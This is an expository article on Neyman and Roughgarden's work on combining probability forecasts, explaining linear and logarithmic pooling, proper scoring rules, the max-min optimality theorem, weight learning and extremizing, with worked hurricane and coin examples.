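# Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on logarithmic pooling: when the geometric mean of odds is the best way to combine forecasts

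## Two standard ways to combine probability forecasts

Forecast aggregation, or opinion pooling, is the problem of combining several probability forecasts of the same event into one. It arises in meteorology, epidemiology, national security, economic policy and almost any other field where people consult more than one adviser or model. Most of the literature concerns two methods. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling converts them to log-odds and averages those, which for a yes/no question is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden have proved several results about how well such methods perform. The best known links logarithmic pooling to the logarithmic score, one way of grading forecasts.

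Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, begin with a meteorologist who advises the governor of Florida. A hurricane is threatening Miami, and the governor must decide whether to order a mass evacuation. The meteorologist consults three weather models about the chance of a direct hit, trusts them equally, and gets 10%, 25% and 70%. The governor wants one number. (An "expert" in this literature is anyone or anything whose forecast goes into the combination, so the three weather models are experts.)

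### Averaging probabilities, averaging log-odds

The linear pool of the three forecasts is their ordinary average, 35%. If the meteorologist trusted some models more than others, each could carry a weight, with the weights adding to 1. For forecasts p₁, …, pₘ with weights w₁, …, wₘ, the pooled probability P is

> P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

Logarithmic pooling needs a change of scale first. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a 25% chance has odds of 1/3 and a 50% chance has odds of 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they run off to infinity in both directions as the probability approaches 0 or 1. The logarithmic pool is the probability P whose log-odds equal the weighted average of the experts' log-odds:

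> ln(P/(1−P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₘ ln(pₘ/(1−pₘ))

For the hurricane the calculation runs as follows.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0.111 | −2.197 |
| Model B | 25% | 0.333 | −1.099 |
| Model C | 70% | 2.333 | 0.847 |
| Average | 35% (arithmetic mean) | 0.442 (geometric mean) | −0.816 (arithmetic mean) |

Log-odds of −0.816 correspond to odds of 0.442 and a probability of 0.442/1.442, or about 30.7%. The meteorologist would therefore tell the governor 35% under linear pooling and a little less than 31% under logarithmic pooling. Unequal weights would change both answers. If model A had half the weight and the other two a quarter each, linear pooling would give 28.75% and logarithmic pooling about 23.8%.

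This differs from the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves, which is not a usable forecast. The geometric mean of 10%, 25% and 70% is about 26.0%, and the geometric mean of the three chances of a miss (90%, 75% and 30%) is about 58.7%. These add up to only 84.7%, so they are not a probability distribution. Dividing each by their sum fixes this, and 26.0/84.7 is again 30.7%. Logarithmic pooling works the same way for any number of outcomes. It takes the weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

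### Forecasts near 0 or 1

When the forecasts are moderate, the choice of method often matters little. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), a philosophical survey of the field, Elkin and Pettigrew imagine three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Linear pooling gives 50% and logarithmic pooling 48.9%, a difference that would affect few decisions. The choice matters more when one forecast is extreme. Below, one expert always reports 50% while the other's report shrinks.

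| Other expert's forecast | Linear pool with 50% | Logarithmic pool with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 44.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 25.05% | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 25.005% | 1.0% |

The linear pool stays above 25% however small the other forecast becomes, because the 50% forecast alone contributes 25 percentage points. The logarithmic pool has no such minimum, and each tenfold cut in an already small forecast divides the pooled odds by roughly the square root of ten. If one expert reports exactly 0%, the logarithmic pool is 0% unless the other reports 100%. In that case the log-odds are minus infinity and plus infinity and have no average. Definitions of logarithmic pooling usually exclude forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% for these reasons.

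Whether this sensitivity is useful depends on why an expert reports a small probability. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives an example where it helps. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under bed 1, sees nothing, and reports 0.04% for that bed and 49.98% for each of the others. Another expert looks under bed 2, sees nothing, and reports 0.04% for bed 2 and 49.98% for each of the others. Anyone who heard both reports should be nearly sure that the monster is under bed 3. The linear pool gives bed 3 only 49.98%, the same as each expert did, while the logarithmic pool gives it about 94.6%.

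The example works because each tiny probability comes from someone who looked under the bed. If one expert had written 0.04% out of carelessness or bravado, the arithmetic would have been the same, and the pooled forecast would have contained almost all of the error. Choosing between the two methods therefore depends partly on how much the difference between 1% and 0.1% should count. The same question comes up when deciding how to pay a forecaster.

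### Proper scoring rules

In an example of Neyman's, someone asks a friend, Skylar, for a forecast of tomorrow's weather and offers to pay her according to how good the forecast turns out to be. A scoring rule is a formula that sets the payment based on the forecast and what happened. One natural formula pays Skylar the probability she gave to the actual weather, so if she said 70% sunny and the day is sunny, she gets 0.7.

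This formula is flawed because it can pay Skylar more for exaggerating than for reporting honestly. Suppose she believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. If she reports those probabilities, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she instead claims to be certain of sun, she gets 1 with probability 70% and nothing otherwise, for an expected payment of 0.7.

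A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can get her highest expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. (Many authors call this "strictly proper" and use "proper" to also include rules under which another report can have the same expected score as the honest one.) There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, but most of the theory and practice uses two of them. Below, x is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened.

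- The logarithmic score is ln(x). It is 0 for a forecaster who gave the actual outcome 100%, and it falls without limit as x approaches zero. Good introduced it in 1952.
- The quadratic score, or Brier score, is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the perfect forecast, which puts 100% on the actual outcome. In symbols it is −(1−x)² minus the sum of the squares of the probabilities given to all the other outcomes. It runs from 0 down to −2. Brier introduced it in 1950.

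Under the quadratic score, Skylar expects −0.46 if she is honest and −0.60 if she claims certainty. Under the logarithmic score, she expects about −0.80 if she is honest, but if she claims certainty she has a 30% chance of scoring minus infinity.

On a yes/no question, a forecaster maximizes the expected score by reporting their true belief, whatever that belief is. A forecaster who believes p and reports r has an expected logarithmic score of p ln(r) + (1−p) ln(1−r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1−p)/(1−r), which is positive below r = p, zero at r = p and negative above it. For the quadratic score the slope is 4(p−r), which changes sign at the same point.

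Under both rules, then, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize a given error. Suppose an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their logarithmic scores are −4.61 and −6.91, a difference of 2.30. Their quadratic scores are −1.960 and −1.996, a difference of 0.036.

Those two losses are in different units, since multiplying a proper scoring rule by a positive constant leaves it proper. It is fairer to compare losses under the same rule at different points on the probability scale. Moving from 1% to 0.1% is a change of 0.9 percentage points. A change of the same size in the middle of the scale, from 50.9% to 50%, would have produced a loss of about 0.018 under either rule. The loss from the change near zero is therefore about 129 times the loss from the change in the middle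 under the logarithmic score, but only about twice as large under the quadratic score.

The logarithmic score depends on ratios of probabilities. Dividing the probability given to the actual outcome by ten always worsens the score by ln(10), or about 2.30, whether the probability falls from 50% to 5% or from 0.01% to 0.001%. The quadratic score depends on the forecast's distance from the truth, and when the truth is "yes", forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are both about as far away as a forecast can be.

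Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of scoring rule as a value judgment. A client who pays by the logarithmic score has decided that 0.01 and 0.001 are quite different forecasts and wants the forecaster to choose carefully between them, while a client who pays by the quadratic score has decided that they are nearly the same. The two pooling methods differ in a similar way. In the table of pooled forecasts, replacing 1% with 0.1% moved the linear pool by less than half a percentage point but cut the logarithmic pool to about a third of its previous value. Neyman and Roughgarden's central theorem shows that the correspondence between scoring rules and pooling methods is exact.

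### How the outcomes are divided

When a question has three or more possible outcomes, the result of logarithmic pooling depends on how the person pooling the forecasts has divided up the possibilities, a complication that doesn't show up in yes/no questions.

An example from Neyman's thesis shows the effect. One expert gives sunny, cloudy and rainy weather probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, or odds of 15:9:1. The other gives 75%, 5% and 20%, or 15:1:4. The geometric means of these odds are 15:3:2, so the logarithmic pool is 75% sunny, 15% cloudy and 10% rainy. If the experts are asked only whether it will be sunny, they give 60% and 75%, or odds of 1.5 and 3. The geometric mean of those odds is about 2.12, so the pooled chance of sunshine drops from 75% to about 68%, even though neither expert has changed their mind.

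The seven points come from the experts' disagreement about the other kinds of weather. One thinks that a day without sun will almost certainly be cloudy, and the other thinks that it will probably be rainy. A geometric mean is small when either number is small, so before rescaling, cloud gets only 13.4% and rain 8.9%, or 22.4% together. If cloud and rain are instead treated as a single outcome, "not sunny", the experts give it 40% and 25%, whose geometric mean is 31.6%. Sunshine gets 67.1% before rescaling in both cases, so it ends up with a larger share when the other outcomes have a smaller total. With equal weights, splitting a category always lowers its pooled probability unless both experts divide it in the same proportions, in which case the split makes no difference.

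Linear pooling has no such dependence. The average of 60% and 75% is 67.5%, however anyone divides the remaining possibilities. This property, called eventwise independence, means that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the experts gave to that outcome. Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling* that the arithmetic average of two probability functions is itself a probability function, without further specification, whereas the geometric pool is defined only relative to a stated list of mutually exclusive outcomes. A report of a logarithmic pool is therefore incomplete without that list. For the hurricane, the same three models could yield one chance of a hit if the list is "direct hit or not" and another if it is "major hurricane hits, weaker storm hits, storm misses."

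Despite its consistency, linear pooling can give different answers depending on whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose that after the three hurricane forecasts come in, a new observation arrives that is twice as likely if the storm will hit Miami as if it will miss, whatever else the models have taken into account. Bayes' rule then doubles each model's odds of a hit. The meteorologist could update each forecast and pool the results, or pool first and update the single number. Logarithmic pooling gives 46.9% either way. Linear pooling gives 46.8% if the meteorologist updates first and 51.9% if she pools first. Theorists call a method externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference. For three or more outcomes, linear pooling is the only eventwise-independent method that also keeps any forecast on which all the experts agree, and it is not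 externally Bayesian. No method can therefore have all three properties, and Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no single pooling strategy suits every occasion.

### The authors and their papers

Neyman is a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment nonprofit, and a former doctoral student of Roughgarden's at Columbia University. Roughgarden is a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, on leave from Columbia, and head of research at a16z crypto. They have written three papers together on combining forecasts.

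- *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, dated February 2021, contains the theorem about logarithmic pooling and the logarithmic score. Neyman and Roughgarden presented it at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) in 2021, and the journal version came out in *Operations Research* in 2023.
- *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) appeared online that November and at EC in 2022. It concerns arithmetic averages of real-valued estimates under squared error, and contains no theorem about the geometric mean of odds, although writers often cite it alongside the earlier paper.
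- *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) appeared online in February 2022 and at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. It shows how to learn the experts' weights for logarithmic pooling over a long run of forecasts, provided that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 20% happen about 20% of the time.

Neyman's thesis, posted online in March 2024, has a chapter on the subject of each paper. A fourth joint paper, *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (AAAI 2022), studies the related problem of how to pay several experts so that they cannot profit by colluding on their reports.

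## The theorem linking logarithmic pooling to the logarithmic score

Neyman and Roughgarden connect scoring with pooling through a quantity they call exposure, a term from finance for how much someone stands to gain or lose from an event. Under the quadratic score, a forecaster who reports a 70% chance that the storm will hit scores −0.18 if it hits and −0.98 if it misses, so her exposure is the difference, 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, she gets −0.357 or −1.204, and her exposure is 0.847. Quasi-arithmetic (QA) pooling averages the experts' exposures instead of their probabilities, then finds the forecast that has this average exposure.

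### Deriving a pooling method from a score

Let G(p) be a forecaster's expected score when she believes p and reports it. On a yes/no question, this is p times her score if the event happens plus 1−p times her score if it doesn't.

> Quadratic score: G(p) = −2p(1−p)
>
> Logarithmic score: G(p) = p ln(p) + (1−p) ln(1−p)

Both curves are U-shaped because a confident forecaster expects a better score than one who reports 50%. Every proper scoring rule has a strictly convex G (one that curves upward everywhere), and any smooth, strictly convex function yields a proper scoring rule.

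The slope of G at p, written g(p), is the exposure. A small rise in p moves a little probability from "no" to "yes", which changes the expected score in proportion to the gap between the two scores. (Her report moves too, but a tiny departure from an honest report costs almost nothing.) Taking slopes gives

> Quadratic score: g(p) = 4p − 2
>
> Logarithmic score: g(p) = ln(p) − ln(1−p) = ln(p/(1−p))

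The QA pool of forecasts p₁, …, pₘ with weights w₁, …, wₘ is the probability P that solves

> g(P) = w₁g(p₁) + … + wₘg(pₘ)

For the quadratic score, 4P − 2 has to equal the weighted average of the experts' 4pᵢ − 2. The weights add to 1, so the twos cancel and P is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, which is linear pooling. For the logarithmic score, g is the log-odds, so the log-odds of P has to equal the weighted average of the experts' log-odds, which is the definition of logarithmic pooling.

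Other scores give other pooling methods. The spherical score is the probability of the actual outcome divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities. Its QA pool of 10%, 25% and 70% is 38.0%, higher than the linear pool's 35% and the logarithmic pool's 30.7%. Exposure under the spherical score flattens out near 0 and 1, so the 10% forecast pulls the pool down less.

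With three or more outcomes, g becomes the gradient of G, a list with one number for each outcome. Only the differences between these numbers matter, since they are the differences in score between outcomes. For the logarithmic score, the number for an outcome with probability x is ln(x) + 1. Taking the weighted average of these numbers across experts, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to add to 1 gives the normalized weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities, which is again the logarithmic pool.

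For some scores with three or more outcomes, no forecast has the required average exposure. The 2021 paper therefore limits its main theorem to scores for which such a forecast always exists, a property it calls convex exposure. The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical scores have this property, as does every continuous proper score on yes/no questions. Neyman's thesis removes the restriction by defining the pool slightly more broadly.

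### The max-min theorem

Suppose a client pays the meteorologist $5,000 plus $1,000 times her logarithmic score. She knows little about hurricanes, so she hires the operators of the three weather models and promises each a third of what the same formula would pay for their own forecast. The $5,000 cancels out, and she keeps $1,000 times the difference between her score and the operators' average score. If she reports 35%, she makes $299 if the storm hits and $102 if it misses, whereas reporting 30.7% makes her $166 either way.

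Theorem 4.1 of the 2021 paper generalizes this. Write s(P; j) for the score of a report P when outcome j happens. The forecaster's profit is

> u(P; j) = s(P; j) − [w₁s(p₁; j) + … + wₘs(pₘ; j)]

For any proper scoring rule with convex exposure, the QA pool is the only "max-min optimal" report, meaning that it maximizes the smallest of these profits across all outcomes. The profit from the QA pool is the same for every outcome, and it is positive unless all the experts with positive weight agree.

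The table gives the gain over the experts' average for the hurricane forecasts. Squared error here is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss), which is half the quadratic score's penalty.

| Yardstick | Pool | Gain if the storm hits | Gain if it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | Logarithmic (30.7%) | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Logarithmic score | Linear (35%) | 0.299 | 0.102 |
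| Squared error | Linear (35%) | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Squared error | Logarithmic (30.7%) | 0.007 | 0.094 |

Each method has the better worst case under its own score.

The proof can be pictured using the graph of G from p = 0 to p = 1 and the line tangent to it at an expert's forecast. The line's height at p = 1 is the expert's score if the event happens, and its height at p = 0 is the score if it doesn't. Since G is convex, the line lies below the curve everywhere except at the point of contact.

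Each expert has such a line, and the weighted average of these lines is another line whose ends are the experts' average scores. For the hurricane under the logarithmic score, it runs from −0.532 on the left (a miss) to −1.349 on the right (a hit). It lies below the curve, and its slope is the experts' average exposure. Moving the line straight up raises both ends by the same amount. It first touches the curve at the QA pool, where the curve has the same slope. In the example, the line rises by 0.166 and touches at 30.7%.

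No other report can do as well in both outcomes. To do so, another report's line would have to be at least as high as the QA pool's line at both ends, and therefore at the QA pool. But the QA pool's line touches the curve there, and the other report's line, which touches the curve elsewhere, is below the curve at that point. With more outcomes, the same argument works with planes instead of lines.

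The logarithmic score allows an even shorter explanation of why the gain is constant. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so before rescaling, the score of the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities equals the experts' average score. In the hurricane example, rescaling divides both geometric means by 0.847, which adds −ln(0.847), or 0.166, to the score whatever the outcome.

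Others had already proved parts of this. Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that on yes/no questions, experts paid by the same score can guarantee themselves a higher total by all reporting what is now called the QA pool. Neyman also notes in the thesis that much of the max-min result follows from Grünwald and Dawid's 2004 work on entropy and worst-case loss.

### Better than a random expert

The theorem compares the pool with an expert chosen at random according to the weights, not with the best expert or the truth. On a yes/no question, at least one expert always scores as well as the pool or better, but it is hard to know beforehand which one. If the storm hits, the logarithmic pool scores −1.182 and model C, which forecast 70%, scores −0.357. If it misses, the pool scores −0.366 and model A, which forecast 10%, scores −0.105.

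The theorem also assumes nothing about the forecasters' accuracy, evidence or calibration. If the three forecasters had picked 10%, 25% and 70% at random, the pool would still beat their average score by 0.166. Neyman thinks the result makes the "wisdom of crowds" a mathematical fact as well as an empirical one. This is right in the sense that the pooled forecast must beat the forecasters' average score, but if the forecasters are bad, the pooled forecast can still be badly wrong.

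Many other pooling methods also beat a random expert. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, study a family of pools that raise each probability to a power r, average the results, take the r-th root and rescale. Linear pooling has r = 1, and logarithmic pooling is the limit as r goes to 0. They prove that under the logarithmic score, every pool with r between 0 and 1 does at least as well as the average expert whatever the outcome, and that this guarantee fails for some forecasts when r is outside that range. The logarithmic pool differs from the others in the size of its smallest gain over the average expert.

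Whether that matters depends on what the forecaster already believes. In the hurricane example, the linear pool has the higher expected logarithmic score if the true chance of a hit is above about 33%, and the logarithmic pool does if the chance is below that. A meteorologist with her own reasons to think a hit fairly likely would therefore expect the linear pool to do better, even though her client pays her by the logarithmic score. The max-min criterion suits someone who has no such view or wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on one.

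### Choosing between the scores

Richard Pettigrew gives a parallel argument for linear pooling in *Aggregating for accuracy*. He imagines consulting several people who have estimated how long the Greenland ice sheet will last. Unless they all agree, the average of their estimates is sure to have a lower squared error than the expected squared error of an estimate picked at random. The difference is the variance of the estimates, which for the hurricane forecasts is 0.065. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the same identity to teams of AI forecasters, where a model can be valuable because it disagrees with the others.

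Pettigrew also proves a converse: for any other way of combining the estimates, there are possible true values for which it does worse than picking one of the estimates at random. The proof assumes the true value can be any number, which makes sense for the lifetime of an ice sheet but not for a yes/no question. In the hurricane example, the logarithmic pool would do worse than a randomly chosen expert under squared error only if the "true value" were above about 1.08, and it can only be 0 or 1. So on yes/no questions, squared error singles out the linear pool only when combined with the max-min criterion, and the logarithmic score likewise needs that criterion to single out the logarithmic pool.

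Under both the logarithmic score and squared error, linear pooling never does worse than the experts do on average, but logarithmic pooling can do worse under squared error. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden, one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and the event happens. The logarithmic pool is 25%, which has a squared error of 0.5625, while the experts' average squared error is 0.53. If the first expert had said 1%, the pool's error would have been 0.83 and the experts' average 0.62. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) makes the same theoretical point about squared error. In its tests of an AI forecasting system, averaging log-odds did not consistently outperform averaging probabilities.

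The case for logarithmic pooling therefore depends on having a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. Neyman prefers it for people who need precision near 0 and 1. A 0.1% chance of a major hurricane may call for no action, a 1% chance for serious preparations and a 10% chance for evacuation. If a well-informed model gives 0.1% and a poorly informed one gives 20%, linear pooling produces about 10% and logarithmic pooling about 1.6%. But a consultant looking for the closest races in an election has little use for the difference between 0.1% and 1%, so Neyman thinks the quadratic score and linear pooling suit that job better.

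The hurricane example gives two reasons for logarithmic pooling. The first is that the governor's decision depends on small probabilities, which the choice of score can reflect. The second is that the model reporting 0.1% is based on more information than the one reporting 20%, but this could be false even when small probabilities matter a great deal. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the right formula depends on what the forecasts represent and how their sources are related, neither of which follows from a scoring rule.

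One can also argue from the pool to the score. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), Pettigrew suggests that a philosopher who has independent reasons to favor one pooling method could use the pairing to defend the corresponding measure of distance. Neyman and Roughgarden offer a practical version of this argument. Experts who can collude can guarantee themselves the largest extra payment by all reporting the QA pool, so a client who wants a logarithmic pool should pay by the logarithmic score.

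### Closeness to the experts, and a set of axioms

Neyman and Roughgarden's second justification is that the QA pool has the smallest weighted average divergence from the experts' forecasts. The divergence from x to an expert's forecast pᵢ is the score that someone who believes x would expect to lose by reporting pᵢ. This is called a Bregman divergence, and for the logarithmic score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the pooled forecast were the true probability, the experts would be less wrong, on weighted average, than if any other candidate were.

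For the hurricane, this smallest average is 0.166, the same number as the guaranteed gain. At 35% the average is 0.171.

The result depends on the direction of measurement. If instead one of the experts, chosen at random, is exactly right, the linear pool loses the least on average under any proper score. For the hurricane under the logarithmic score, a report of 35% loses 0.148 on average and a report of 30.7% loses 0.152. *Geometric and Arithmetic Likelihood Aggregation for Diffusions with Heterogeneous Volatility* (2026) sets out the identities behind both results. Someone who uses the logarithmic score can defend either pool as the one closest to the experts, so the max-min theorem is a better basis for choosing between them.

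The third justification is a set of axioms adapted from work on averages that Kolmogorov and Nagumo published independently in 1930. Pooling produces a weight as well as a probability, so that the result can be pooled again with other forecasts. The axioms for yes/no questions are as follows.

- The weight of the pool is the sum of the experts' weights.
- The order and grouping of the forecasts make no difference.
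- The pooled probability changes continuously with the weights.
- Pooling identical forecasts returns the same forecast.
- Shifting weight from a lower forecast to a higher one raises the pool.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the methods satisfying these axioms are exactly the QA pools, and they extend the result to more outcomes with a more complicated version of the last axiom. Linear and logarithmic pooling are both QA pools, so the axioms support QA pooling in general but don't determine which score to use. The fourth axiom is also debatable. Neyman and Roughgarden acknowledge that when two experts reach the same low probability from different evidence, the combined forecast perhaps should be even lower.

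### Learning the weights

So far the weights have been given. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) sets each language model's weight to the amount it wagers. Neyman and Roughgarden instead learn the weights from a track record. For each of T questions, the person pooling the forecasts chooses weights before the experts report, because someone who saw the forecasts first could pick weights that produced almost any desired answer. Once the experts have reported and the outcome is known, the pool gets its score. Regret is the difference between the pool's total score and the total that the best fixed set of weights would have earned. The best fixed weights are a demanding benchmark because a good mixture of experts can do much better than any one of them.

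For a given set of forecasts and a given outcome, the QA pool's score is a concave function of the weights. Moving the weights in whichever direction would have improved the last score is therefore a sound way to learn, and the algorithm, online gradient descent, does this in steps that get smaller over time. If the score is bounded, as the quadratic score is, total regret is at most

> 3M√(mT)

where m is the number of experts and M is a limit on the size of g. Regret per question shrinks toward zero even if an adversary chooses all the forecasts and outcomes, though it may do so slowly. With three experts and the quadratic score, M can be 2, and the guaranteed limit is about 0.10 per question after 10,000 questions and 0.01 after a million. Actual regret may be much smaller.

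The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so with logarithmic pooling a single question can cause a loss that later questions can't make up. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* gives an example, shown here with 100 questions. On the first question, expert 1 gives the event a probability of e^(−100), expert 2 gives it 50%, and it happens. If the experts have equal weight, the pool is about e^(−50) and scores −50. Expert 2 scores −0.69, then predicts the other 99 outcomes perfectly, so putting all the weight on expert 2 would have scored −0.69 in total. With T questions, an adversary can force a regret of about T/2, swapping the experts' roles if the algorithm starts by favoring expert 2. Linear pooling avoids the problem because the 50% forecast here keeps the pool at 25% or more, and earlier researchers had found ways to learn its weights under the logarithmic score.

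Neyman and Roughgarden rule out the example by assuming that the experts are calibrated, because calibrated experts almost never give a probability of e^(−100) to something that then happens. The adversary still controls how the experts' forecasts are related to one another. Under this assumption, expected regret grows no faster than √T log T, so regret per question again shrinks toward zero. The algorithm is a variant of gradient descent that takes smaller steps for experts whose weights are already small. Neyman and Roughgarden also show that algorithms of this type with a constant step size cannot improve on order √T. The √T log T bound still holds without exact calibration if no expert ever understates the probability of an outcome by more than some fixed factor.

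## When averaging log-odds makes the right use of the experts' evidence

The max-min theorem assumes nothing about what the experts know, so it doesn't tell us whether the pooled forecast is close to what someone would believe after seeing all of the experts' evidence. That depends largely on how much of the evidence the experts have in common.

### Averaging evidence and adding it

Log-odds are a natural unit for evidence. Suppose an expert starts from a prior, meaning the forecast that someone without special information would give, and then observes E. Bayes' rule says that

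> new log-odds = prior log-odds + ln(chance of E if yes / chance of E if no)

The last term is the strength of the evidence. If the experts share a prior, averaging their log-odds leaves the prior unchanged and averages the evidence. Neyman describes the logarithmic pool as the belief of a hypothetical expert with evidence of average strength. Someone who had seen all the experts' evidence would usually have stronger evidence than that.

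Suppose two experts start at 1/2 and each reports 2/3. The right way to combine their forecasts depends on what they saw.

- A coin has an unknown chance of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the experts are forecasting whether tomorrow's flip will be heads. Both watched the same flip today, and it came up heads. Between them they have seen one head, so the answer is 2/3.
- The coin and the question are the same, but each expert watched a different flip, and both flips came up heads. Between them they have seen two heads, so the answer is 3/4.
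- The coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability, and the experts are forecasting whether it is two-headed. Each watched a different flip come up heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to do this, so each flip doubles the odds, from 1 to 2 to 4, and the answer is 4/5.

The example of the fair or two-headed coin comes from *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016). In that example, the flips are independent given which coin it is, so the experts' log-odds add. With the coin of unknown bias, knowing how tomorrow's flip will land does not make the other flips independent, because they all still depend on the bias. A second head therefore adds less evidence.

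Linear and logarithmic pooling both give 2/3 in all three cases. To get the right answers, one would have to multiply the average log-odds by 1, 1.58 and 2 respectively. Forecasters call this adjustment extremizing.

Satopää and colleagues describe extremizing as moving the average toward the nearer of 0 and 1, whereas Neyman describes it as moving the average away from the prior. These agree when the prior is 1/2 but can conflict otherwise. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both report 25%. If their prior was 50%, each has evidence of 3 to 1 against, and the combined forecast should be 10%. If their prior was 10%, each has evidence of 3 to 1 in favor, and the combined forecast should be 50%, so moving the average toward 0 would be a mistake.

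The same is true of the three hurricane forecasts of 10%, 25% and 70%, whose plain logarithmic pool is 30.7% whatever the prior. If their evidence were independent given the outcome, the combined forecast would be about 8% with a prior of 50%, and 87.5% with a prior of 10%, so the pool can't make the right use of the evidence in both cases. Real weather models share much of their data, so neither 8% nor 87.5% would be a sensible forecast in practice.

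### A case where the weights can be calculated

Neyman's thesis describes a class of problems in which a weighted sum of log-odds is exactly the Bayesian answer. The prior is 1/2, and each expert i sees a number τᵢ. If the answer is yes, the numbers come from a multivariate normal distribution with means μᵢ. If it is no, the means are −μᵢ, and the variances and correlations are the same as before. Expert i compares the heights of two bell curves at τᵢ, and the squared terms cancel, leaving

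> ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) = 2μᵢτᵢ/σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the variance. Each forecast therefore reveals the number behind it (unless μᵢ is zero, in which case the number is uninformative). Someone who sees all the numbers makes the same comparison with the joint distribution, and the result is again a weighted sum of the τᵢ. Claim 2.4.2 of the thesis rewrites it in terms of the forecasts:

> ln(P/(1−P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₘ ln(pₘ/(1−pₘ)), with wᵢ = (σᵢ²/μᵢ)(Σ⁻¹μ)ᵢ

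Here Σ is the covariance matrix and μ is the list of means. The weights don't have to add to 1, so Neyman calls this a generalized logarithmic pool. With a different prior, the same weights apply to the difference between each expert's log-odds and the prior's.

The formula is simplest when the experts are equally well informed and every pair of signals has the same correlation r given the answer. Each of the m experts then gets a weight of 1/(1+(m−1)r), which is the same as multiplying the average log-odds by m/(1+(m−1)r). The table shows the results for five experts who all report 20%.

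| Correlation r | Weight on each expert | Multiplier on the average log-odds | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 1.67 | 9.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.217 | 1.09 | 18.1% |
| Approaching 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 20% |

The plain geometric mean of odds is right only in the last row, where the experts have all seen nearly the same evidence. Adding experts has a limited effect if their signals are correlated. As m grows, the multiplier approaches 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.5 it never reaches 2.

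When some experts are better informed than others, the weights can be quite uneven. Suppose two signals both have variance 1, with means of 2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives the first expert a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, because the second signal is half the first plus noise. With a higher correlation, the second expert's weight would be negative.

The evidence doesn't have to be normally distributed. Neyman cites a result of Babichenko and Garber (2021) for evidence that comes in separate pieces, which are independent given the answer and each known to some of the experts. Suppose there are three pieces, and each of three experts knows a different two. Adding up their log-odds (again with a prior of 1/2) counts every piece twice, so half the sum, or 1.5 times the average, is exactly right.

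### When nobody knows the overlap

These calculations require knowing how the experts' evidence is related, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. An example adapted from Satopää and colleagues shows how serious this problem can be. Someone draws one of four cards at random, and the chance of an event depends on the card. Expert 1 learns only whether the card is one of A and B, and expert 2 learns only whether it is one of A and C.

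| | Card A | Card B | Card C | Card D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event, version 1 | 100% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Chance of the event, version 2 | 40% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

If the card is A, both experts report 60% in either version. The right combined forecast is 100% in version 1 and 40% in version 2. The prior is 50% in both versions, and each possible pair of forecasts is equally common in both, so no formula that uses only the forecasts and the prior can give the right answer in both. In version 2, the right forecast is below the prior even though both experts correctly moved up from it.

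An information structure is a full description of what each expert might observe and how the observations relate to each other and to the answer. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden study how well a method can perform when the information structure is unknown. They measure success by the approximation ratio, which is the fraction of the possible improvement over the prior that the method achieves. If the prior has an expected squared error of 10, pooling all the experts' evidence would reduce it to 2, and a method reduces it to 6, then the method's ratio is 0.5.

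Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a ratio above zero. Suppose each of two experts sees a random bit, and the quantity to estimate is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match (their XOR). Each expert always reports 1/2, although their bits together determine the answer. Their information is complementary, since neither bit helps predict the answer without the other.

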